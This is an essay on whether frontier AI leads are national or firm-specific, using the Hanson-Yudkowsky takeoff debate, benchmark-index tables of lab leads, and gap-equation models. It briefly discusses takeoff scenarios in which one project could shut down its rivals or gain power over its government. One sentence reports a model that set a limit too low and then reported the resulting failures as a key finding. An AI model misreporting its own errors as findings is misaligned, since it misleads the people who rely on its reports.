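# Why frontier AI leads may be national rather than firm-specific

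## The claim that AI leads belong to countries, and its origins

The strongest AI models come from a handful of companies, nearly all American and most in or near San Francisco. These companies often overtake one another. Companies in other countries, chiefly China, stay some months behind whichever American company is ahead. One explanation is that advances spread quickly among American companies, through people who change jobs, shared investors and suppliers, and publications, but reach companies abroad more slowly. On this view, a lead in AI belongs more to a country than to any firm in it.

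A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs a short drive south. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is another frontier lab. The closest Chinese followers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, both in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI in Beijing. Nationality is an imprecise label for these labs because ownership and location can differ. Google DeepMind, the division behind Google's Gemini models, has its head office in London, so classifying labs by ownership counts a good deal of work done in Britain as American.

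### Two propositions

The claim is that a single company's lead in AI is short-lived but its country's lead persists. The natural measure of both is the lag, the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current capability. A firm-specific lead is one company's advantage over all others, including those in its own country. A national lead is the advantage of a country's best model over the best model from anywhere else, whichever of the country's companies made it.

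Either proposition can be true without the other. Suppose companies A and B are in one country and C is in another. If A and B swap first place every three months while C always trails the leader by eight months, both propositions hold. If instead A leads in January, C in April and B in July, company leads are just as brief, but there is no lasting national lead. If A stays eight months ahead of both B and C for years, its country has a durable lead, but that lead depends entirely on A. If A closed or moved abroad, B would be level with C and the country would no longer be ahead.

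A country with more labs could also produce something like the observed pattern even if no labs shared knowledge. Suppose there are six equally good labs, five in one country and one in another, and chance decides each quarter which has the best model. The country with five labs would lead five-sixths of the time, and the leading company would change often. But that country would hold first place for twelve quarters in a row only about 11% of the time. Real labs keep their staff and chips from one quarter to the next, which makes long runs more likely than that. Still, an unbroken lead of several years probably also requires either knowledge that spreads faster within the country than across its border, or a lasting advantage that the country's companies share, such as more computing power.

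### What a lead consists of

A lead has several parts. One is ideas, such as a new training method that a researcher could write down in a few pages. Another is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and carry with them but can't fully write down, such as a sense of which small change will ruin a training run. The others are data (text, code, human ratings and practice tasks), compute (the computing power a lab uses to train, test and run models) and the trained model itself, a very large file of numbers.

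The ingredients of frontier AI spread in different ways. People can share an idea in conversation, and the lab that had it first still has it. Tacit knowledge spreads mostly when people move between labs. A chip in use for one company's training run is not available for another's. A model file can be copied perfectly, so most American labs guard theirs, while open-weight developers let anyone download them. Economists use the word spillover for knowledge that one firm pays to produce and another uses without paying its full cost. Spillovers of ideas and tacit knowledge would explain why company leads are short. A national lead could rest on any of the ingredients, including compute, so evidence that company leads are short is not necessarily evidence for the usual explanation of national leads.

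### One project or many: the 2008 debate

People were debating whether an AI lead stays where it starts before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks, on a blog they both wrote for, about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" was slang for very rapid self-improvement. They disagreed about the speed of takeoff and about what they called locality, which is whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest or innovations would spread among many projects that advanced together.

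Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood years before most people that computer tools could improve one another. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. AI Impacts, a research group, summarizes Hanson's broader view as being that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a bigger one once in a while. If that is right, even the best project relies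 mostly on knowledge that others produced.

Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Leaks narrow the gap, because rivals copy whoever is doing best, and shared standards make the leaks easier to use. Firms that buy from each other share in each other's gains. Firms that own large stakes in each other are less bothered by losing and may share more information. But unequal resources widen the gap, as do early wins that make later wins easier. Legal barriers can also keep competitors from sharing at all.

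Hanson's examples were lawnmowers and cell phones, and his list does not include a firm's location. Yet many of the factors on it depend on location. Two labs in San Francisco recruit from the same pool and often share investors and suppliers, while a lab in Hangzhou has fewer such ties to either and faces more legal barriers to forming them. Adding national borders to Hanson's list therefore leads to something close to the national view.

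Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added others, including "recursivity", which is how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He focused mostly on this factor. He also doubted that AIs would have much to trade. AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that an improvement to one system's code was of little use to another, and he expected improvements, and the compounding gains from them, to stay within the project that made them.

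Yudkowsky's starkest example was a race between states to run human minds on computers. The first state gets working researchers-on-a-chip one day before anyone else, on hardware that runs them at ten thousand times human speed. That one-day lead amounts to some 27 years of research, even before the researchers find ways to speed themselves up. He used the scenario to show that races become less stable once the researchers are themselves part of the technology, though he did not believe it as a forecast. He also allowed that one group's advantage does not cascade very far if each group gets most of its research from outside, which bears directly on whether leads are national.

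Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start in a confusion of styles and then converge, after which groups that share standards pile up improvements together and loners rarely beat them. On this point the years since have gone Hanson's way. The frontier labs nearly all build on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and a trick that works for one lab has a fair chance of working for the next. The same post has aged less well elsewhere. Hanson dismissed as fantasy the hope of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and today's models came out of something much nearer to that than to Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense facts that Hanson admired. (He could answer that the raw data turned out to be most of what humans have written, and he did say that AI would need to inherit a large share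 of human knowledge.)

Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. He based his estimate partly on history. His June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity* argued that the first groups to take up each new mode of growth gained a smaller advantage each time. During the debate he attributed this mainly to information, which leaked much more easily by the time of farming and industry. He therefore expected the next jump to be worldwide, unless the new barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than those of the farming and industrial eras. The border between the United States and China is a far weaker barrier than the one between species, but a barrier does not need to be that strong to delay an advance by several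 months.

### Why the leading nation does not run away

In a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky returned to locality and applied it to countries. He asked why, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further ahead of the runner-up every year. His answer was that improvements soon cross borders. He compared China, whose economy was growing at about 8% a year, with Australia, at about 3%. China was growing faster because it could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because no human genes entered the chimpanzee population.

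This early objection to durable national leads is reasonable, but it explains only why a lead does not keep growing. A lead can last without growing. If everything one country discovers reaches another exactly eight months later, the follower improves as fast as the leader but stays eight months behind. The growth figures also describe whole economies, in which much of what a poorer country imports is decades old and public, whereas a lead in AI consists of the newest few months of work, some of it secret. Nearly all of Yudkowsky's answer is therefore compatible with the national view, which requires only that knowledge move more slowly between countries than between companies in the same country.

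*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson 2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought, takes up the same dispute on a larger scale. It considers a world with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Economic growth might then keep accelerating, so that an initial lead widens until one country produces more than 99% of the world's output. Of several objections, Davidson finds one fairly convincing, that laggards might keep up by copying technologies the leader worked hard to develop. Yudkowsky gave the same answer in 2013. Davidson still concludes, tentatively, that the leading AI country could probably outgrow everyone else, though not automatically. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay added that leaks and spying would dwindle once hardly any humans held the secrets.

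### Between one project and the whole world

Yudkowsky's report also described two extreme scenarios. In the local one, a few leading projects publish little and have incompatible designs, and a seven-day lead widens during takeoff until the first project can shut down its competitors. In the global one, many projects trade improvements freely, each gets most of its progress from outside, and laggards catch up easily. Yudkowsky leaned towards the first, mostly because he expected very large returns once an AI could improve itself. Hanson's point about convergence had moved him somewhat towards the second, as had the example of open-source chess programs, which progressed faster because their developers shared algorithms.

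He noted that the features on each list might not go together, and in today's industry they don't. There are few leading projects and they keep much of their research to themselves, as in the local extreme, but their designs are similar and their leads over one another are small, as in the global one. He used countries only as analogies in his two scenarios, whereas the national view gives them a direct role. On that view, things go roughly as Hanson expected inside the leading country, while some of the obstacles that Yudkowsky described still apply at its border.

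Whether AI leads belong to companies or countries affects who would hold power during a takeoff. If one company had a long lead over everyone, the people in control of it might come to outmatch their own government, and no domestic competitor could check them. If the lead is national, a company that tried to act alone would soon face a domestic competitor with nearly the same system, and the government with authority over all the companies would be best placed to gather power. Other countries would then have the most to fear. In that case, a company that paused on its own would lose first place to a domestic competitor but barely set its country back, while a country that paused would use up its lead. All of this depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the leads. A company's three-week lead would hardly matter in a five-year takeoff but could decide the outcome of a ten-day one.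 Near the end of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson remarked that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of.

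## How long company leads and the American lead have lasted

Comparing a lead with the length of a takeoff requires measuring the lead on a scale that fits models released years apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that a single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is stronger. To get a longer-lasting scale, the group built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, 41 by June 2026, into one number per model.

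### How the index works

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets one capability figure, C, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope s. The model's expected score on that benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Take an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models at 140, 150 and 160 should score about 12%, 50% and 88%. Models at 110 and 120 should both score close to nothing, so this benchmark can't separate them, but an easier one can. Many models have taken several of the same tests, which lets a computer estimate all the figures together and link a 2023 model to a 2026 model that has no test in common with it.

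Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be scored, and old scores shift a little whenever new results are added. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded and helped write the paper behind the method, though Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code.

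### From points to months

The top score rose from about 137 in September 2024 to about 159 in April 2026, or 14 points a year. At that pace, a seven-point gap equals six months of progress.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is the lag as defined earlier, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present score. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. If progress is steady, the backward-looking gap is the difference in points divided by the leader's pace, and the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's pace. For example, a leader that is seven points ahead and improving by 14 points a year was at the follower's level six months ago. If the follower is improving by 10.5 points a year,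 it will need eight months to reach the leader's present score.

Models also arrive at intervals, so a follower's lag grows daily between releases and then drops all at once. This makes any lag in months somewhat ambiguous. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, five weeks after OpenAI's o1, and R1 scored above every American model older than o1. One could defensibly say that DeepSeek was one month behind, counting from o1's release, or four months behind, counting from the release of the best model that R1 had beaten.

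### Who has held first place

The table lists each period in which a company held the top ECI score, starting with GPT-4. Scores up to spring 2026 come from one set of estimates that Epoch AI published in late May. Later scores come from separate estimates by scaling01 and Epoch AI, so small differences among them mean little.

| Company | First day in the lead | Record-setting models (ECI) | Days in the lead |
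|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mar 14, 2023 | GPT-4 (126) | 356 |
| Anthropic | Mar 4, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (127) | 36 |
| OpenAI | Apr 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o (128–129) | 72 |
| Anthropic | Jun 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | 84 |
| OpenAI | Sep 12, 2024 | o1-mini, o1 (137–143) | 194 |
| Google | Mar 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (145) | 22 |
| OpenAI | Apr 16, 2025 | o3 (147) | 84 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Jul 9, 2025 | Grok 4 (147) | 29 |
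| OpenAI | Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro (150) | 103 |
| Google | Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153) | 23 |
| OpenAI | Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex (154–156) | 70 |
| Google | Feb 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (157) | 14 |
| OpenAI | Mar 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro (158–159) | 96 |
| Anthropic | Jun 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (160) | 30 |
| OpenAI | Jul 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra (162–166) | 123, perhaps with a break |
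| Anthropic | Nov 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | about a week before a near-tie |

Claude Fable 5.1 may have interrupted OpenAI's lead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives it a score of 164, above GPT-5.6 Sol and below Astra. If Fable 5.1 came out before Astra, Anthropic led for some weeks in the summer. Astra came out around the start of September, since Jozefiak (2026), writing on September 9 in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, says it was released the week before.

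Half of the fifteen completed spells lasted 72 days or less, which fits the claim that company leads are short. But OpenAI held first place for 1,098 of the 1,336 days between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2, about 82% of the time. Rivals took the lead from OpenAI seven times before November 2026, and OpenAI regained it within 84 days each time. OpenAI therefore seems to have had a lasting edge, if only in how often it released new models, which counts against the idea that first place simply circulates among companies.

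The leads were usually small, though. Grok 4 passed o3 by 0.16 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 each took the lead by less than one point. The uncertainty ranges for the old and new leaders' scores overlap at every change of leading company up to spring 2026. A ranking doesn't show that many of these spells in first place were closer to ties than to leads.

### The American lead

Every company in the table is American-owned. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For each day, its analysts took the best Chinese score and found the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The newest models in the analysis date from December 2025, so the analysis is now about a year old.

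Comparing how long another American company and a Chinese company each took to beat the same model shows more directly whether a company's country matters. An average lag does not show this, because American companies trail the leader too. The figures below are the months between model launches, calculated from Epoch AI's scores, except that the Chinese figure for GPT-4 is Epoch AI's own and uses its looser one-point rule.

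| Model to beat | Another American company | A Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 11.7 months (Anthropic) | about 14 months |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | 3.2 months (Google) | 7.2 months (Alibaba) |
| o3 (Apr 2025) | 2.8 months (xAI) | 9.4 months (Moonshot AI) |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 3.4 months (Google) | 8.4 months (Moonshot AI, Alibaba) |

GPT-4 does not fit the national view well. OpenAI's lead over its American rivals was nearly as long as its lead over Chinese companies, so for most of 2023 the advantage belonged to one firm. From o1 onwards, American rivals took about three months to catch up and Chinese companies took seven to nine. xAI's win over o3 was really a tie. If ties count as matches for both countries, Google matched o3 in under two months and DeepSeek in seven and a half, so the difference remains. However, the later pattern is based on only three models, all from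 one company and released within nine months of each other.

Not every American lab kept up. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, the same as a model DeepSeek had released the previous December and well below R1. Meta stayed behind the best Chinese labs until April 2026, when its Muse Spark scored 155, about five points above the best Chinese model of the time. Whatever spreads among American labs did not help Meta much that year. China is the closest foreign follower by a fair margin. Mistral, the leading French lab, scored 135 with its Medium 3 in May 2025, when R1 was already at 140.

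Newer estimates of the Chinese lag in the first half of 2026 range from four to seven months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a fair proxy for the lag. Epoch AI measured that gap at an average of four months for January to late May 2026, up slightly from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Its newer method is more generous to the follower than the one behind the earlier seven-month figure, so the two figures don't show that China nearly halved its lag. The newer method resamples the benchmark results many times and treats an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring a higher score outright raises the estimate to six months.

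The same analysis found an average gap of eight points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The data support any of these numbers, and the choice among them depends mostly on how one defines the gap.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, is the latest Chinese model with a careful public estimate of its lag. scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI of 155.5 and placed it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months using fitted trend lines. Small differences in scores would change this estimate. In Epoch AI's May estimates, Codex scored 155.9, slightly above K3, and with those numbers the range would be 5.3 to 7.1 months.

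scaling01's forward-looking gap is a good deal longer. It starts from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group in April 2026 and which scaling01 puts at about 161. On the national trend line, Chinese models reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after its release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The trend lines of Moonshot and Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese labs, get there around the end of 2026. A reader who hears that China is five months behind might expect it to have today's best American model in five months, and on these estimates it won't.

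The American jump in November may have widened the gap further. If the best Chinese score had grown from K3's level at 16 points a year, the fastest Chinese pace in scaling01's estimates, it would have been about 161 when Fable 5.2 scored 174. That 13-point gap is about eleven months of progress at the old American pace. This is a rough extrapolation across different versions of the index, and a strong Chinese release since July would overturn it.

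### November 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, Epoch AI scored it at 174, with GPT-6 Astra next at 169. At 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 by November 17. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the top models on the index.

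OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 about a week after its release. That was too little time to copy it, since training alone normally takes months and testing comes after that. OpenAI's model must have been nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out. The four-month gap was therefore between Anthropic's newest product and OpenAI's previous one, and the two companies' actual positions were much closer.

The conversion to months is also doubtful here. Astra had set its own record only about two months earlier, so the frontier was moving faster than 14 points a year and five points took less time than usual. Astra's score of 169 is uncertain too. Lee's analysis first gave it 166, and the three-point revision is more than half the size of Anthropic's lead.

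The two companies had also been this close on February 5, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.3 and 155.9. Because the models came out on the same day, neither company can have caught up by copying or reacting to the other's finished model. Near-ties like these might mean that both labs had absorbed the same ideas months earlier, or only that they had similar chips, budgets and staff. The release dates are too coarse to show which explanation is right.

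### Measures that disagree

The choice of index affects the Chinese lag more than the order of the American companies. Kimi K3 placed third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking by an independent testing firm. Using that index, scaling01 calculated a Chinese lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months based on the trend lines, with Google already behind the Chinese leaders. If the trends hold, Chinese models will pass American ones on this index in late 2027, whereas on the ECI the trend lines never cross.

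scaling01 explains the difference by what goes into each index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis weighting, which people set by hand, whereas the ECI estimates how hard and how informative each benchmark is. K3 is very good at the kind of work the first index favors. It ranked first, ahead of Fable 5, in a contest for building attractive web pages. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. So the Chinese lag in mid-2026 ran from nothing to more than half a year, depending on the task. For general capability the ECI seems the better guide. Someone who mainly wants web pages has less reason to care about it.

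K3 does better in Moonshot's own published results, where it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested long documents or cybersecurity.

Among American companies, too, the leader varies by subject. When GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead, it scored a record 170 in mathematics in Lee's breakdown but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the November models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, such as chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first outright despite its weak software engineering, whereas the ECI has it nearly tied with Fable 5.2.

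### What release dates and benchmarks miss

A company can have a model well before its public release date. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The table of leaders excludes this model because Anthropic never released it generally. Counting it from April, at scaling01's estimate of 161, would give Anthropic the lead until GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in July and shorten OpenAI's spring lead from 96 days to 33. American labs may also spend longer on safety testing than Chinese labs, which scaling01 guesses could add a month to the true gap. None of these figures include models that companies keep entirely internal.

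The index may also misstate the length of the American lead. Epoch AI's May list includes DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max but has no score for either, so the best Chinese model that spring may have been better than the best one with a score, and the lead shorter than the index suggests. But developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more, and their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, that would make the American lead longer than it looks. Benchmark scores also leave out much of what a model costs to run and how many copies a country has enough chips to run.

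Scores are also a loose guide to how well models do useful work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output as they would a colleague's. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were two points apart on the ECI at the time, both met 65% of the requirements, but the graders would have sent all of the work back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit too low, which left 22% of the runs without an answer, and then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

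## A model of copying within and across borders

American labs have recently caught up with one another in about three months, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average in Epoch AI's estimates. Faster copying among the American companies could explain the difference, but so could their advantage in chips, money and staff. A short equation puts both explanations in the same terms and helps identify observations that would distinguish them. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative round figures, chosen to give lags of roughly the right size.

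### The gap equation

Let g be the follower's gap, counted in months of the leader's progress. By that measure the leader advances one month per month. The follower's own work yields 1 − d months of progress each month, where d is its shortfall. A shortfall of 0 means that the follower's own work is as productive as the leader's, and a shortfall of 1 means that the follower would stand still if it could not copy. Let k be the copying rate, the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Copying then adds kg, so a lab that is far behind gains more from it than one that is nearly level. The gap changes at the rate

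dg/dt = 1 − (1 − d) − kg = d − kg

When the gap equals d/k, copying exactly makes up for the shortfall and the gap stays constant. A wider gap shrinks towards d/k and a narrower one grows towards it. From a starting gap g₀,

g(t) = d/k + (g₀ − d/k)e^(−kt)

so the distance from the steady gap halves every ln 2/k months, or about 0.69/k. The shortfall affects where the gap settles but not how quickly it gets there. It also has a second meaning. At the steady gap the follower moves at the leader's pace, with 1 − d of each month's progress coming from its own work and d from copying, so d is the share of its progress that it owes to the leader.

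While the leader's pace is steady, g equals the lag. After a sudden leap, g can exceed the lag, because a follower can be a year's worth of ordinary progress behind a leader that was at its level only a few months ago.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses three ways a lab short of compute might keep up. It can find better methods itself, replicate its rivals' methods, or train on the outputs of its rivals' models, which is loosely called distillation. In the equation, a shortage of compute raises d, a lab's own discoveries lower d, and replication and distillation raise k.

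Economists have used equations of this kind since 1966, when Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a country's productivity grows faster the further it is behind the leading country. Benhabib and Spiegel explain in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2002) that, in this model, every follower's productivity eventually grows at the leader's pace and stays at a fixed ratio to the leader's.

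### The same lags from different causes

Suppose one follower is in the leader's country and settles two months behind, and another is abroad and settles seven months behind. Either of two cases could produce these gaps. In case A, both followers have a shortfall of 0.7, but copying closes 35% of the gap each month at home and only 10% abroad. In case B, copying closes 10% of the gap each month for both, but the shortfall is 0.2 at home and 0.7 abroad, perhaps because the foreign lab has much less compute. Case A is the pure form of the national view, and case B is the main alternative to it.

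The last column of the table gives the gap six months after the leader makes a breakthrough worth six months of ordinary progress.

| Follower | d | k | Steady gap (months) | Half-life (months) | Gap six months after the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, home | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Case A, abroad | 0.7 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Case B, home | 0.2 | 0.10 | 2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
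| Case B, abroad | 0.7 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

Average lags cannot distinguish the two cases, but the speed of recovery from a breakthrough can. The breakthrough widens the gap at home from two months to eight. Half of the extra six months disappears within two months in case A, but takes nearly seven months to disappear in case B. The foreign follower behaves the same way in both cases, so evidence about China alone cannot distinguish them. The evidence must show whether American labs recover faster than Chinese ones or merely start from closer behind. A mixture of the two cases is also possible. With d = 0.4 and k = 0.2, the home follower again settles two months behind, and half of the extra gap disappears in three and a half months.

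Real breakthroughs give a rough idea of how fast copying happens. An Epoch AI essay describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, although it knew only the outlines of the design. The team's version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. After OpenAI announced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several labs followed within months. The same essay mentions a rumor that Anthropic had the method working within about two weeks. If the rumor is right, domestic copying can be far faster than case A assumes, at least for an idea that other labs were already close to. But DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI first showed the o1 models, and R1 came within a few points of o1 on the ECI.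 That is also much faster than a half-life of seven months would suggest, so the border slowed copying of this breakthrough much less than case A assumes.

A fast recovery by American labs would count against case B as it stands, but it would not prove that knowledge travels faster among them. A lab that hears of a new method still has to run experiments to find out which version works, and then train a model with it. More compute speeds up both steps, so it probably raises k as well as lowering d. Epoch AI notes that two of the smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which would be odd if copying had spared them the experimental work. A better test of how fast knowledge travels would compare labs with similar compute in different countries.

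### What a pause would reveal

Another possible test is what happens if the leader stops. A follower that never copies makes up a two-month gap in two months. One that relies on copying takes longer, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer, and near the end it has only its own work. Starting from the steady gap, the time to catch a leader that has stopped is

ln(1/(1 − d))/k

which is 3.4 months at home in case A, 2.2 months at home in case B, and 12 months abroad in either case. So a seven-month lead could give a country a year in which to pause before anyone overtook it.

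*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies the same gap equation to an AI leader and follower, but works backward to estimate how much copying would fit two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are that the follower is four to eight months behind, and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Copying must supply about 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. In a version where research speeds up as AI improves, Gan gets a copying rate of 10.6% a month. That is close to the foreign rate in the table but isn't evidence for it, because both judgments are guesses and the result is sensitive to the assumed lag.

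### The effect of having several firms

The earlier example of six labs showed that a national lead can outlast company leads even when nobody copies anything. The difference is large even with only four labs, three of them in one country, if each lab has a one-in-four chance of being ahead in any period. The probability that the country with three labs leads for four periods in a row is (3/4)⁴, or 32%. For any one lab named in advance, it is (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. Once the country takes the lead, it keeps it for four periods on average, while a single lab keeps it for one and a third.

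Having more labs also makes the average lead larger, because the best of several equally good labs is usually ahead of a single one. Suppose five equally good labs in one country vary independently around the same level, following a bell curve, and the best is on average two months ahead of the runner-up. The number of labs alone then puts the best of the five about three and a half months ahead of one equally good lab abroad, which is half the observed Chinese lag. But China has several serious labs, and the average lead over the best of three such labs is only about one month. The number of firms can therefore explain much of why national leads last longer than company leads, but probably not much of why the Chinese lag is so long.

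Copying also increases the advantage of having many labs. If labs in one country learn from each other quickly, more of them stay close enough to the top to have a real chance of leading next. Without copying, a country with five labs might have only one that could take the lead.

### Step-by-step innovation

The gap equation has no room for changes of leader, because a follower with any shortfall approaches its steady gap and never draws level. Economists' models of step-by-step innovation add the missing element of chance. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, imagine industries with two firms each, whose technology improves in equal steps. The firms are either level or one step apart. When they are level, each makes a breakthrough at rate n₀, and whichever succeeds first takes the lead. The laggard then draws level at rate n₋₁ + h, where n₋₁ comes from its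 own research and h from copying, which costs it nothing. Over a long period the share of time that the firms spend level is

(n₋₁ + h)/(2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

Suppose each firm gets ahead at a rate of 0.1 a month when the two are level. If the laggard catches up at a rate of 0.4 a month, the firms are level two-thirds of the time and a lead lasts two and a half months on average. If the laggard catches up at 0.1, the firms are level only a third of the time and a lead lasts ten months on average. Faster copying shortens leads and makes the leader change more often, because either firm may be the next to get ahead once they are level. This resembles the American labs much more than the smooth gap equation does.

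The 2005 model caps the gap at one step because it assumes that a laggard automatically learns the leader's old technology whenever the leader advances. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) drops the cap, so a lead can reach any size, though a laggard can still erase all of it with a single success. A 10% chance each month of erasing the gap shrinks the expected gap by 10% a month, just as k does. But the laggard's own research contributes to that chance, whereas in the gap equation it affects only d. If the step-by-step model is closer to the truth, a quick recovery may come from a lab's own research as easily as from copying. Compute raises the same difficulty for the test above.

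In both models, a laggard has to catch up with the leader before it can take the lead. In AI, a company can go from clearly behind to first with one release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aghion and colleagues say their main results would still hold if a successful laggard moved slightly ahead of the leader, which makes this difference less important.

Firms in these models also choose how much research to do. They do the most when they are level, because one success then puts them ahead. Easy copying makes a lead less valuable, which discourages research, but it also puts firms level more often, which encourages it. In the 2000 version, a little copying nearly always speeds up progress, while a lot always slows it down. The gap equation leaves out these effects and takes the leader's pace as given.

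Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the limit in which every lab publishes each finding immediately. This makes k infinite in the gap equation, so the gap vanishes whatever the shortfall. In Gan's model, where labs compete for a prize but share a risk of catastrophe, no lab can get ahead and each bears all the risk that its research adds, so they all slow down. A takeoff that takes 18 months when three labs race takes 69 months under immediate publication. Gan adds that real publication falls short of this limit because it is delayed, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read it too. The last point matters most here because publication raises the copying rate abroad as well as at home.

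### What the gap equation leaves out

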